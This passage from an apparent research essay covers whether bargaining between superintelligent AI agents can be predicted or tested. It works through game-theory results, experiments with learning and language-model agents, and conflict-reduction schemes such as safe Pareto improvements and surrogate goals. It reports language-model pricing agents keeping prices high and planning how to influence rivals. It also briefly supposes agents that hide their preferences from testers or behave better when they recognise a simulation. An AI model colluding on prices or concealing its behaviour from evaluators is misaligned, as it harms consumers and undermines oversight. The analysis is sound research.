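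In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, agents with the same welfare measure did slightly worse with agents from other runs than with their training partners, while agents with different measures did much worse. Stastny and colleagues scored outcomes from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best result by one of the welfare measures. In the grid game, separately trained tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total payoff and 0.95 when both also penalised inequality. When the two agents used different measures, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player used which measure.

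A disagreement about fairness could thus be nearly harmless or ruinous in the same game. The harm arose partly because agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it, as the players do in Clifton's uneven version of Chicken.

The LOLA agents had no explicit welfare measure. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, separate runs of the same method settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other. In the grid game, most runs led to fairly equal outcomes, so the result of training was reasonably predictable there, while in Bach-or-Stravinsky it depended on chance.

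### Conventions and equilibria among language models

Those agents were small networks that each learned a single game. Language models start with broad knowledge and can adapt during an encounter. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random from a larger group. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could remember only its own recent encounters, but the whole group came to share a single name.

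Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents with no history showed no preference among them. An observer would have missed this bias by testing agents one at a time, but could have measured it by running many groups and then forecast the likely winner. The forecast would have been uncertain, and adding agents committed to a different name could have made it fail, since a large enough minority could overturn the convention. The agents had no conflict of interest, because every name was worth the same to all of them.

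Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extended Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents that behave more like language models, which choose their words partly at random and do not reliably take the best action given their beliefs. Each of Kang's agents picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, weighted by current probability, and plays the best reply to it. As evidence accumulates, the agents settle on hypotheses that lead to the right decision, and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

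The proof for these agents requires each to have a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the opponent's actual strategy. It also excludes a class of games that have no equilibrium without randomisation, such as rock–paper–scissors. Matching pennies belongs to that class, so the theorem does not conflict with Foster and Young's.

Kang then had two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a market in which a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy it. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds. Some agents chose an action directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. Others predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. A third group inferred the opponent's whole strategy and simulated several plans against it. In one test, Kang counted how often play late in the game matched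 any of the equilibria under study. In another, the prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The table shows the range of results across the five games.

| Late rounds consistent with | Direct choice | Predict next move | Infer strategy and plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
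| The equilibrium in the prompt, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned during play | 69–100% | 60–100% | 91–100% |
| The equilibrium in the prompt, payoffs learned during play | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

(The agents that chose directly scored 100 per cent in four of the five games in the first row and 0 in the market for quality.)

The agents therefore reached some equilibrium easily, but they reached a particular cooperative one only with both forward planning and a prompt that described it. Kang interprets the second test as evidence that a model can carry out a given equilibrium once it has favourable beliefs about its opponent. The prompt supplied those beliefs and selected the equilibrium, rather than the agents' reasoning. Both players were copies of one model with the same instructions, so the experiment does not test what would happen if two developers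 described different equilibria.

### Pricing agents

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, examined markets in which firms sell identical products and the firm with the lowest price gets all the customers. If the firms compete only once, they should charge little more than their costs. If they compete repeatedly, equilibrium prices can fall anywhere from that level to nearly the monopoly price. Bichler and colleagues therefore call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory", and try to explain which prices emerge by looking at how firms learn.

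They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million periods, 25 pairings had ended up near the competitive price, though the theory allows many other outcomes. An observer who knew which algorithms the firms used could therefore have made a good forecast. The three exceptions also depended on the algorithms. Two included UCB, a method that tries options that might still prove better than they look, and the third paired two other specific methods.

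The speed of learning also matters, because a dispute between powerful agents might end long before their behaviour settles. Pairs of algorithms settled within 10,000 periods when they could work out what every possible price would have earned, while some others took several million. The learning theorems put no limit on how long settling can take.

Bichler and colleagues then used language models as the sellers. In one arrangement, the model set a price in every period after seeing the full recent history, including its rival's prices. In another, it saw only a summary of its own results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods, with a probability for each. When both firms used the first arrangement, prices stayed high and consumers kept 15 per cent of the available surplus. When both used the second, prices fell close to the competitive level and consumers kept 95 per cent.

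To find out which differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed them one at a time in a market where the products were not identical. They measured prices on a scale from 0, for the one-shot equilibrium, to 1, for the price that maximises the firms' joint profit. Prices stayed near 1 when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history each roughly halved the figure, and all the changes together reduced it to 0.13. When the models had full histories and could see the rival's prices, they discussed how to influence the rival in at least 96 per cent of their written notes, compared with at most 6 per cent when they saw only summaries of their own results.

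A forecaster who knew only which model the firms used would not have predicted any of this. Even the full details of a deployment did not always determine the outcome. In a market with three sellers using the first arrangement, prices repeatedly collapsed and recovered. With four sellers using it, early attempts to raise prices failed, but from period 74 all four charged the maximum. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once, so the difference may be due to chance rather than the number of sellers. They also do not claim that the patterns are equilibria, because they did not test whether a seller could have gained by changing its strategy.

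### Whether knowledge of training could replace theory

The third premise of the argument from multiplicity is that theory cannot supply the priors and focal points of superintelligent agents that do not yet exist. One reply is that a forecaster could infer them from the agents' training history instead of deriving them from rationality. Such agents would probably descend from systems trained by people, and the developers of those systems would know the data, objectives and practice partners used in training. Developers could also choose these with bargaining in mind, so they might be able to select an equilibrium as well as predict one.

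The experiments support this reply. Changing the learning algorithm, welfare measure, prompt or information changed the outcome in ways that researchers could measure and often reproduce. Training can also change what a system expects others to do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of language models, each a base model and a version trained further to suit human preferences. The base models were better at predicting people's choices in games with many rounds, winning 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games the further-trained models usually did better, and their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. The study tested predictions about humans, not the models' own moves, but such expectations help determine which equilibrium players reach.

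Random initialisation limits what a developer can know in advance, because the random numbers that start a training run can affect how an agent later bargains. Torges suggested this, and the LOLA agents that settled on different outcomes are an example. A stated objective does not remove the uncertainty. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total payoff, but some of these learned to produce the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs.

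But developers can estimate the effects of chance during training by repeating a small training run many times and counting how often each outcome occurs. They can also test a finished agent to find out which habits it has acquired. If two developers each have an even chance of producing an agent that insists on Bach or one that insists on Stravinsky, the risk of a clash is one half, though nobody can say beforehand whether one will happen. Once both agents exist, tests might reveal whether they will clash, but this requires access to both, which rival developers may refuse to give.

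Self-modification is a more serious difficulty. Nearly all of this evidence concerns agents whose learning rules or models stayed fixed. A superintelligent agent might rewrite its bargaining policy or design a successor with a different one. Its training would still influence what it chose to change, but a forecaster would have to predict each redesign as well as the behaviour that followed. The third premise is therefore too strong for agents close to systems that people have trained and tested, and more plausible for agents separated from them by many redesigns. An agent that chose to make its original policy permanent would be an exception, because its training would remain a good guide to its behaviour.

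Reflection could make superintelligent agents' bargaining easier or harder to predict. If it led them all to the same bargaining principle, differences in training would matter little, and a forecaster would only need to identify that principle. If they mostly used it to refine the intuitions they began with, their training would still help a forecaster predict their behavior. Prediction would be hardest if they reflected enough to abandon their trained habits but not enough to agree on replacements.

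## What observation can and cannot test

The last premise of the argument from multiplicity is that observation cannot settle predictions about superintelligent bargaining, even in principle. This premise is easy to confuse with the weaker claims that no relevant data exist yet and that data from weaker agents may not apply to much stronger ones. There is some reason to accept both weaker claims, but neither implies that the predictions are untestable.

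Nobody has yet observed superintelligent agents bargaining, which is a good reason for low confidence in today's predictions of how they would do it. That reason would no longer apply once such agents had dealt with one another a few thousand times, but the evidence could come too late if one of their first serious disputes were decisive.

Whether results from weaker agents carry over to superintelligent agents depends on what produced them. The high prices that language models charged in Bichler and colleagues' markets may reflect habits that a stronger model would lack. Researchers can repeat the experiment with successive generations of models to see whether the result fades. But even a steady trend may break once agents gain an ability that changes the game they are playing, such as checking each other's commitments. Results that follow from incentives alone should fit stronger agents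 better than weaker ones, because stronger agents presumably make fewer mistakes.

The claim that no data could ever favour one prediction over another is much stronger. It has several theorems behind it.

### Any finite history fits some equilibrium

The folk theorem describes average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody can observe. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, asked what an observer could learn from a limited number of rounds. If the players are patient enough, any sequence of actions over any finite number of rounds fits some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. This result also requires either that the players' payoffs can vary independently, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, or that the repeated game has a steady equilibrium that each player prefers to some other steady equilibrium.

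To prove this, suppose an observer has recorded *T* rounds of play. Take two equilibria of the repeated game, one of which is better for every player. The players follow the recorded actions for *T* rounds and then play the better equilibrium forever. If anyone departs from the recorded actions, they all switch at once to the worse equilibrium and stay there. Departing can bring a gain only during the *T* rounds, while the loss lasts forever, so patient players never depart. After the *T* rounds they are playing an equilibrium, so nobody has a reason to leave it.

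In Rasmusen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and the other player loses 2. Suppose both players defect in round one, only player 2 defects in rounds two and five, and only player 1 defects in rounds three and four. These five rounds look like aimless quarrelling, even though they can be part of an equilibrium in which both players expect to cooperate forever from round six, and to defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. A discount factor of 1/2 is enough to sustain this equilibrium.

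Rasmusen concluded that "some models are empty because they have no observable implications", and that a modeller who favours one equilibrium has to explain why the players would choose it. This is the best support for the sceptic's premise, but the theorem first fixes the number of rounds and then requires the players to be patient enough for that number. If the observer knows how patient the players are, a long enough record can therefore rule out every equilibrium.

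In one version of Chicken, both players get 0 if both yield. If only one stands firm, that player gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both stand firm, they crash and each loses 9. Suppose they repeat this game with a discount factor of 0.99. A player who always yields never loses more than 1 per round, so no equilibrium can give either player an average below −1. If the players do not randomise, they can therefore crash at most 11 times in a row. A twelfth crash would make the plan worse for at least one player than yielding from the start, even if they never crashed again. After 11 crashes, they must also go at least 33 rounds before the next one. With a discount factor of 0.999 the limit rises to 117 crashes in a row, and with 0.9 it falls to one.

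A similar limit applies when players randomise. Each crash lowers the pair's combined payoff by 18, and in every other outcome their payoffs add up to zero. Since the two can lose at most 2 per round on average, crashes can make up at most one ninth of all rounds, with later rounds counting for less. Suppose the players don't mind waiting, but the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round. It then lasts 100 rounds on average, and in any equilibrium, pairs average at most about 11 crashes. An observer who watched many pairs and counted an average of 20 crashes could reject all of the equilibria.

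The theorem also covers only the actions that players took, not what they would have done otherwise. In Rasmusen's Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, which fits many equilibria. But if one of them defects once, they take turns exploiting each other forever and average 3 each, although the victim could get 7 per round by overlooking the defection. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame-perfect in this game unless the players are very impatient. Nobody can return two countries to a peaceful year to see how each would have answered an attack, but an experimenter could do something similar with software agents by restoring both from saved copies, inserting a single defection and watching how they respond.

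### How often equilibrium players could crash

Suppose many pairs each play this game of Chicken once. If a player expects the other to stand firm with probability *q*, standing firm is worth 1 − 10*q* on average and yielding is worth −*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/9. The game therefore has three Nash equilibria: one in which only player 1 stands firm, one in which only player 2 does, and one in which each stands firm with probability 1/9. The players never crash in the first two equilibria, and they crash in 1 of 81 games, or about 1.2 per cent, in the third.

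Different pairs may play different equilibria, but any mixture gives an overall crash rate between 0 and 1/81. Suppose 30 pairs out of 1,000 crash. Even if every pair were playing the equilibrium with the most crashes, the chance of 30 or more crashes would be less than one in 50,000. The observer can therefore reject the hypothesis that every pair is playing an equilibrium, without knowing which equilibrium any pair chose.

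The observer can reject only the joint hypothesis that the payoffs are as stated and that the players are rational, play a Nash equilibrium and choose independently. The last assumption is doubtful, because the players may have seen something that the observer doesn't know about. Suppose a mediator privately advises each player. Eight times in 17, the mediator tells only player 1 to stand firm, eight times in 17 only player 2, and once in 17 both. A player told to stand firm thinks there is a one in nine chance that the other was told the same, and so is just willing to comply. A player told to yield knows that the other will stand firm, and so yields. If both follow this advice, they crash about 5.9 per cent of the time.

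Economists call this arrangement of private signals a *correlated equilibrium*. No other arrangement can produce more crashes in this game, as long as the players share a common prior about the signals. The predicted limit of 5.9 per cent therefore holds whatever private information the players have about each other's plans.

| What the observer assumes about the players | Possible crash rates |
|---|---|
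| Nash equilibrium with independent choices | 0 to 1.2% |
| A common prior and any private signals | 0 to 5.9% |
| Common knowledge of rationality only | 0 to 100% |

If the observer assumes only common knowledge of rationality, any crash rate is possible. A player should stand firm whenever it thinks the other has less than a 1/9 chance of standing firm, and two players who both think this will crash. The sceptic is right that if two new kinds of agent have no common prior and no record of each other, even a high crash rate would not show that either was irrational.

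This changes if agents can see how others have behaved. Suppose a quarter of pairs crash because each player stands firm half the time. A player who knows this record should yield, since standing firm would lose 4 on average and yielding would lose 0.5. If the crash rate stays at 25 per cent, the agents either are not learning from the record, have payoffs that differ from the stated ones, or have reason to think their opponent is unusual. Under Foster and Young's theorem, rational players can keep mispredicting each other, but the theorem mainly concerns games of pure conflict. An observer could also have each player bet a small sum on the other's choice. A player who bets at even odds that the other will stand firm, and then stands firm too, is not maximising the stated payoffs.

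### When payoffs and beliefs are unknown

These tests require the observer to know the payoffs, or at least to have independent evidence about them. Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, concluded that "almost anything" players do could be an equilibrium of some game. Ledyard showed that, in a game where players have private information, one can make any undominated strategies an equilibrium by changing the sizes of the players' payoffs, without changing how each player ranks the outcomes. A strategy is undominated if no alternative is always better.

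Chicken shows how much such a change can matter. If each player loses 1.1 in a crash instead of 9, both still rank the outcomes in the same order, with a crash last. But in the equilibrium where both randomise, they now crash 83 per cent of the time. An observer who knew only the rankings could not rule out equilibrium play at any crash rate below 100 per cent.

Ledyard's *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* concludes, as quoted in a review, that assumptions about utilities, priors and equilibrium have meaningful implications only in combination. Ledyard therefore did not conclude that the theory is empty.

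This problem also arises outside games and without multiple equilibria. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, showed that if an analyst knows nothing about a single agent's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions could come from an agent that maximises expected utility. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, considered an observer who sees what a decision-maker does but doesn't know what it learns or which models of the world it considers. The observer can rule out almost nothing except that the decision-maker came to believe something it had given a probability of zero. *Misspecified Bayesianism* finds a few more restrictions when the uncertain quantity has no upper limit, such as ruling out some shifts towards beliefs that give extreme values more weight.

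Predictions about superintelligent bargaining remain testable in principle despite these theorems, which apply equally to the claim that a particular shopkeeper wants to make money. People test that claim with other evidence about what the shopkeeper wants and knows, and the same approach could work for artificial agents. An agent with the original payoffs in Chicken would be indifferent between losing for certain and a gamble with a one in five chance of a crash and a four in five chance of a win. An experimenter could offer such gambles outside any negotiation, estimate how bad the agent thinks a crash is, and then test whether it bargains accordingly.

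An agent trained to earn points may care about something else, so the experimenter cannot read its payoffs off the scoring rule. An agent that expects others to see the results also has a reason to pretend that conflict would do it little harm, for the same reason that Fearon's states exaggerate their strength. Both problems make preferences harder to measure, and a skilled deceiver might defeat any particular test. But whether agents can hide their preferences from every test depends on their abilities and the tester's, and can't be inferred from the existence of several equilibria.

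### Drawing conclusions without choosing an equilibrium

Economists often study data from games with several equilibria, for example when two firms decide whether to enter a market that can support only one. Boyan Jovanovic in 1989 and Elie Tamer in 2003 did influential early work on what an analyst can learn from such data without assuming a rule for choosing among the equilibria. The analyst can usually narrow the quantity of interest only to a range of possible values, a situation economists call *partial identification*.

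Suppose an observer knows all the payoffs in Chicken except the loss from a crash, which is *c* for each player. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each stands firm with probability 1/*c*, so the crash rate under Nash play is at most 1/*c*². If the observer sees crashes in 4 per cent of a very large number of encounters, *c* can be at most 5. If the players may also have had private signals, the highest possible crash rate is 1/(2*c* − 1), and *c* can be as high as 13. This range is wider because it rests on weaker assumptions, which also make it less likely to be wrong. In both cases the observer learns something about the players' preferences but not which equilibrium any pair played.

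De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, surveyed this research and found that multiplicity need not prevent estimation and sometimes even helps. The investment game illustrates how it could help. In that game, a player who invests gets *θ* if the partner also invests and *θ* − 1 if not, while a player who stays out gets 0. If both players in a pair invest, an observer who assumes Nash play learns that *θ* is at least 0. If another pair facing the same *θ* stays out, the observer also learns that *θ* is at most 1, which narrows the range to between 0 and 1. De Paula also warned that analysts who ignore multiplicity may choose the wrong model.

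History can narrow predictions too. In *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games*, Passadore and Xandri (2024) studied a model of government debt with many equilibria. They worked out which outcomes were consistent with at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium given what had happened so far, and used this to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a crisis without identifying which equilibrium a country was in. Repeated Chicken has the same feature. A crash can occur in the first round in equilibrium, but after 11 crashes in a row, another cannot occur for at least 33 rounds.

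These methods work best for predictions that all the equilibria share. A rule that selects one equilibrium, such as risk dominance, is harder to test because, by Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, its prediction can depend on higher-order beliefs at levels no observer could check. An experimenter can still find that a certain kind of agent usually plays the risk-dominant equilibrium. Much like the facts about training described earlier, that finding would describe those agents without confirming that rationality requires them to play it.

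### Wars that theory cannot single out

Scholars of war have debated a similar limit for decades. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* called the onset of war "theoretically indeterminate". In Gartzke's argument, two states in a crisis take whatever they know into account when they bargain, so what they know can change the terms of a settlement but cannot explain why they failed to reach one. What they don't know cannot influence their demands. If the states are rational, their estimates are right on average, so whether a crisis ends in war depends on errors nobody could have predicted.

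Gartzke thought researchers could still predict peace, because they can identify states that have no quarrel or no means to fight. They can also say which groups of states are better at revealing their resolve without fighting. But a handful of case studies could never refute such a theory, because even if the theory is correct, the same conditions will sometimes lead to war and sometimes not.

Gartzke originally claimed that large samples could provide a sharper test. Suppose two states dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. War costs state A $20 and state B some amount between 0 and *C* that only B knows, with every amount equally likely. A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. Gartzke calculated that B would fight half the time, so about half of crises that met the conditions for war should end in war.

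Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, pointed out that the calculation was wrong because A would demand less, since it also wants to avoid paying for a war. A's best demand is 40 + *C*/2, and the probability of war is 1/2 − 10/*C*. If *C* is 50, A demands $65 and war follows 30 per cent of the time. If *C* is 20 or less, there is no war. Because researchers cannot measure these costs well, they don't know what frequency of war would confirm the model.

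Even comparisons are risky, because states with more to lose do not always fight less. With *C* at 50, raising A's cost from $20 to $40 cuts the probability of war from 30 to 10 per cent. But if A's cost rises from $10 to $20 while *C* rises from 20 to 50, the probability of war rises from 25 to 30 per cent. Coletta and Gartzke warned that the two quantities may well vary together in real data.

In *Paradigm Shift*, a review of the bargaining theory of war, Lake and Wan (2025) still accept Gartzke's basic point that if states on the verge of war cannot know each other's private information, outside observers cannot know it either. Yet they credit the theory with real progress, such as using the openness of democratic politics to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. They see doubts about whether leaders are rational as the main challenge to the theory.

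In *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, Kenkel and Ramsay (2016) modelled a crisis as a single offer that the other side accepts or rejects. They used data on states to estimate military strength and the costs of fighting, which they could not measure directly. Because they assumed that the data came from equilibrium behaviour, their method can show how well an equilibrium model fits but cannot separately test whether the states were in equilibrium.

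Gartzke's limit on prediction comes from private information, so it may be less severe for artificial agents. Gartzke allowed that researchers might predict wars if they knew what both sides were hiding. Outsiders almost never know this about two hostile governments. An auditor with access to two AI systems might, as long as the systems could not hide their plans from the auditor too.

### Predictions that people could state now

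The most useful predictions here would hold in every equilibrium and under every bargaining procedure, since nobody knows how superintelligent agents would negotiate. Fey and Ramsay derived several such predictions for states in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011). They used the *revelation principle*, under which any equilibrium of any procedure has the same outcomes as a simple procedure in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. Anything true of all such simple procedures is therefore true of every equilibrium of every procedure.

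When a side's cost of war is private but both sides know the odds of victory, a higher private cost never makes war more likely in any equilibrium. Suppose instead that a side fought in 20 per cent of disputes when war would cost it 0.3, but in only 10 per cent when war would cost it 0.1. If it behaved in each case as if it had the other cost, its gains and losses over the two cases would add up to a gain of 0.02. It would therefore gain by pretending in at least one case, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

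Fey and Ramsay describe such comparisons as testable, and for AI systems the test could be quite direct. An experimenter could run the same negotiation thousands of times from the same starting point, changing only one agent's cost of conflict and hiding the change from the other agent. The prediction is that the agent will not fight more often when fighting costs it more. Different runs might follow different equilibria, but the prediction would still hold on average if the hidden cost did not influence which one the agents followed. If the agent did fight more often, the assumptions of rationality, equilibrium and correctly measured costs could not all be true. The change must stay hidden because a cost that both sides know about alters the game, and the agents might respond by moving to a different equilibrium.

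A second result is that when each side's cost of war is private, a side can expect better terms for being more willing to fight only if there is some chance of war. If two agents would never fight under any circumstances, their settlements should not depend, on average, on either agent's private cost of war. If an experimenter found that such a pair still gave a better deal to the agent with the lower private cost, that would be evidence against equilibrium play, unless the experimenter had missed some way in which the agents revealed their costs.

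Peace is harder to guarantee when the sides are unsure about each other's strength. Suppose the strongest possible version of each side would expect to win with probability 0.7. Each would refuse any settlement worth less than 0.7 minus its losses from war. Under a procedure that always kept the peace, weaker versions could get the same terms by imitating the strongest, so the procedure would have to satisfy both of the strongest versions at once. This is impossible if the two sides' losses from war add up to less than 0.4. Fey and Ramsay proved that in such cases every procedure carries some risk of war, provided that either side can always reject a deal and fight.

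That theorem applies to superintelligent agents only if they can neither verify each other's strength nor bind themselves to an agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosures would let them do both. The theorem is also hard to refute, because it implies only that the probability of war is above zero. A thousand peaceful disputes would be consistent with a probability of one in a million.

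The limits on clash rates give firmer predictions. Suppose two agents face a one-shot dispute like Chicken, and both think a clash would be 100 times as bad as giving way. If they play a Nash equilibrium with independent choices, they should clash in at most one encounter in 10,000. If they have a common prior and private signals, the limit is about one in 200. If agents with well-measured preferences clashed in 5 per cent of a large number of trials, both descriptions would be wrong, and the most likely explanation would be that the agents had badly mistaken beliefs about each other. That result would support the worry about conflicting priors, while a rate close to zero would count against it for agents of that kind.

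Predictions based on training are more specific but less secure. Stastny and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents from different developers will clash more often than agents from the same developer, especially if their developers taught them different ideas of fairness, but no theorem guarantees this. If the gap between same-developer and cross-developer pairs shrank towards zero as models became more capable, that would be evidence that stronger agents find shared rules on their own. A gap that persisted or grew would be evidence against that.

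Observers could not test a forecast about one decisive encounter by waiting for it to happen, because neither war nor peace would refute a forecast that gave war a probability of 1 per cent or 60 per cent. They could learn more by restarting copies of the same agents in many simulated disputes, although agents that recognised a simulation might behave better in it than in a real dispute. The forecaster would therefore need evidence that the agents could not tell the difference, or that it did not affect their behaviour.

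## Reducing conflict without predicting the outcome

People may be able to reduce conflict between superintelligent agents even if nobody can predict which equilibrium the agents would reach. An intervention helps if outcomes are better with it than without it, and that can be true in every equilibrium. For example, a ban on nerve gas reduces the expected deaths from war however likely war is, unless the ban also makes war more likely.

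### When such work could matter

Technical work aimed specifically at conflict between AI systems makes a difference only if advanced systems would sometimes fail to avoid destructive conflict on their own. They might fail because they do not mind the damage, for example if training has made them spiteful, or because they become able to wage such a conflict before they become able to prevent one.

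Second, such work must add something to ordinary alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what their overseers want. It does if aligned systems could still get into fights that their overseers would reject on reflection. For example, an aligned system might lock in a bargaining policy before anyone understood its consequences. Torges points out that both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Work on conflict also adds something if it helps when alignment fails. Developers might be able to make a system less spiteful by changing its early training, even if they could not give it the goals they wanted.

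Sceptics reject the first condition. They argue that a superintelligence would have strong reasons to become good at bargaining, so humans could teach it almost nothing. This is persuasive where the obstacle is a lack of skill, because the agents would probably find any method that would benefit every party and that they could adopt at any time. The objection is weaker where two skilled agents follow incompatible rules and any shared rule would favour one of them. It also assumes that the agents will reconsider how they bargain, which their training or an early commitment may prevent.

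### Making conflict harmless

One proposal, the safe Pareto improvement, tries to avoid having to predict which equilibrium agents will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) with the example of two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where oil has just been discovered. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission that understands strategy better. A commission can send an army to claim the desert or use the army only to defend existing borders. If both claim the desert, a devastating war follows. The parliaments don't know how the commissions will bargain and are unwilling to guess the probabilities.

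A country could also claim the desert by sending only its leader, without raising an army. Neither commission would normally choose this, because an armed rival would invade. But the parliaments can publicly bind both commissions to the unarmed options and reward them as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as war. The table lists payoffs for Aliceland first and Bobbesia second.

| Who claims the desert | Default payoffs, with armies | Payoffs that guide the commissions under the new instructions | What the countries get |
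|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same claims. If those claims would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other payoffs stay the same. In the equilibrium where both commissions randomise, each claims the desert with probability 1/4, so the new instructions prevent a war one time in 16. The parliaments don't need to know this probability to see that the new instructions can't leave either country worse off. Each instruction must take effect only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise a country would gain by sending an army against an unarmed rival.

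The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The evidence on focal points gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, since labels can affect people's choices. For example, Aliceland would get 1 instead of 2 if it alone would have claimed the desert with an army but neither country would send its leader. The improvement is therefore safest for agents that respond to payoffs and ignore labels.

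*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an outsider who decides which game a group will play. The outsider can sometimes compare the games without predicting how the group would play any of them, by using assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related.

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. In Clifton's example, a target loses 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threatener carries it out. Suppose the target adopts the goal of protecting a worthless coin and treats the coin's destruction as a loss of 100. The threatener can now threaten the coin, and the target is as likely to give in as before. If the two sides misjudge each other, the threatener destroys the coin and nobody loses anything they originally valued. The threatener has a reason to threaten the coin instead if it would lose less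 by destroying the coin than by carrying out the original threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the target need not change its preferences in general, as long as it gives in to threats against the coin as readily as to the original ones.

Both schemes require each side to verify how the other's agent makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes agreements that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. In its example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each gets −10 if both send navies and 2 if both make announcements. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

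The countries first write their choices on paper and reveal them, then carry out the plan they have agreed for that combination. Under this *token game*, a payoff of −10 becomes −4, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and 5 stays the same. The improvements come partly from actions that neither country would take by default, such as one claiming the whole seaway with its navy while the other only announces a claim. The relative incentives stay the same because every payoff changes by the same formula. If both write "navy", they still go to war half the time, because the seaway is not valuable enough to remove war completely while improving every other outcome in proportion.

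### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Suppose each side gets 50 on average from an agreement and −100 from conflict. If their demands clash with probability *c*, each expects 50(1 − *c*) − 100*c*. Raising the conflict payoff from −100 to 0 gains each side 100*c* if their demands stay the same. When *c* is 0.1, the expected payoff rises from 35 to 45. When *c* is 0.001, the gain is only 0.1. A forecast of *c* would help people decide how much effort to put into the change, but they do not need one to know that the change would help.

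However, agents that no longer fear conflict may demand more, much as people with insurance may take fewer precautions. If the clash rate rises to 0.3, each side expects 50 × 0.7 = 35, the same as before the change, and at any higher rate both sides are worse off. The break-even rate in this example is three times the original rate, so if the original rate was above one third, no increase could cancel the gain. People who would have been harmed only by the fighting still benefit, because the extra clashes are harmless.

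Safe Pareto improvements are meant to prevent this by making agents bargain as if conflict were still as harmful as it was originally. But an agent that expects the improvement to protect it could choose a more aggressive strategy beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part in an improvement only if doing so does not encourage their counterparts to demand more. It has suggested two possible tests for this. Under *participation independence*, an agent's demands do not depend on whether its counterpart takes part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, its demands do not depend on whether it expects its counterpart to take part.

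Suppose a developer plans to give its AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and takes greater risks until then because it knows that threats will eventually be harmless. The AI's later demands might not depend on whether its counterpart takes part, but foreknowledge would already have made the developer's bargaining position more aggressive. If agents insist on foreknowledge independence, adopting surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments may be important, because an agent that already cares about the coin has something to lose by provoking threats against it. The Center considers the choice between the two tests an open question.

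### What renegotiation can guarantee

Even if a change would benefit everyone, each agent needs a reason to adopt it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied whether agents have such a reason when they submit programs that can read one another. Each agent has beliefs about which program the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong.

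One proposal is to use *renegotiation programs*, which start with a default strategy and work out the result if both sides followed their defaults. If that result would be wasteful and the other program can also renegotiate, each program proposes an outcome at least as good for both sides as the default result. They switch to that outcome if their proposals match and otherwise keep to their defaults. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are deciding what values to give a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share and the other demands 80 per cent, and by default the clash ends with one of them triggering a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, the agents make the same demands, but both then try to seize control without using such devices.

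If an agent is certain that others will not punish it for using a renegotiation program, then by its own estimate it always does at least as well with one as without one. Not punishing it means that, if renegotiation fails, the others' programs respond exactly as they would have responded to its default strategy. But the proposals still have to match, so the agents seem to face the original problem again.

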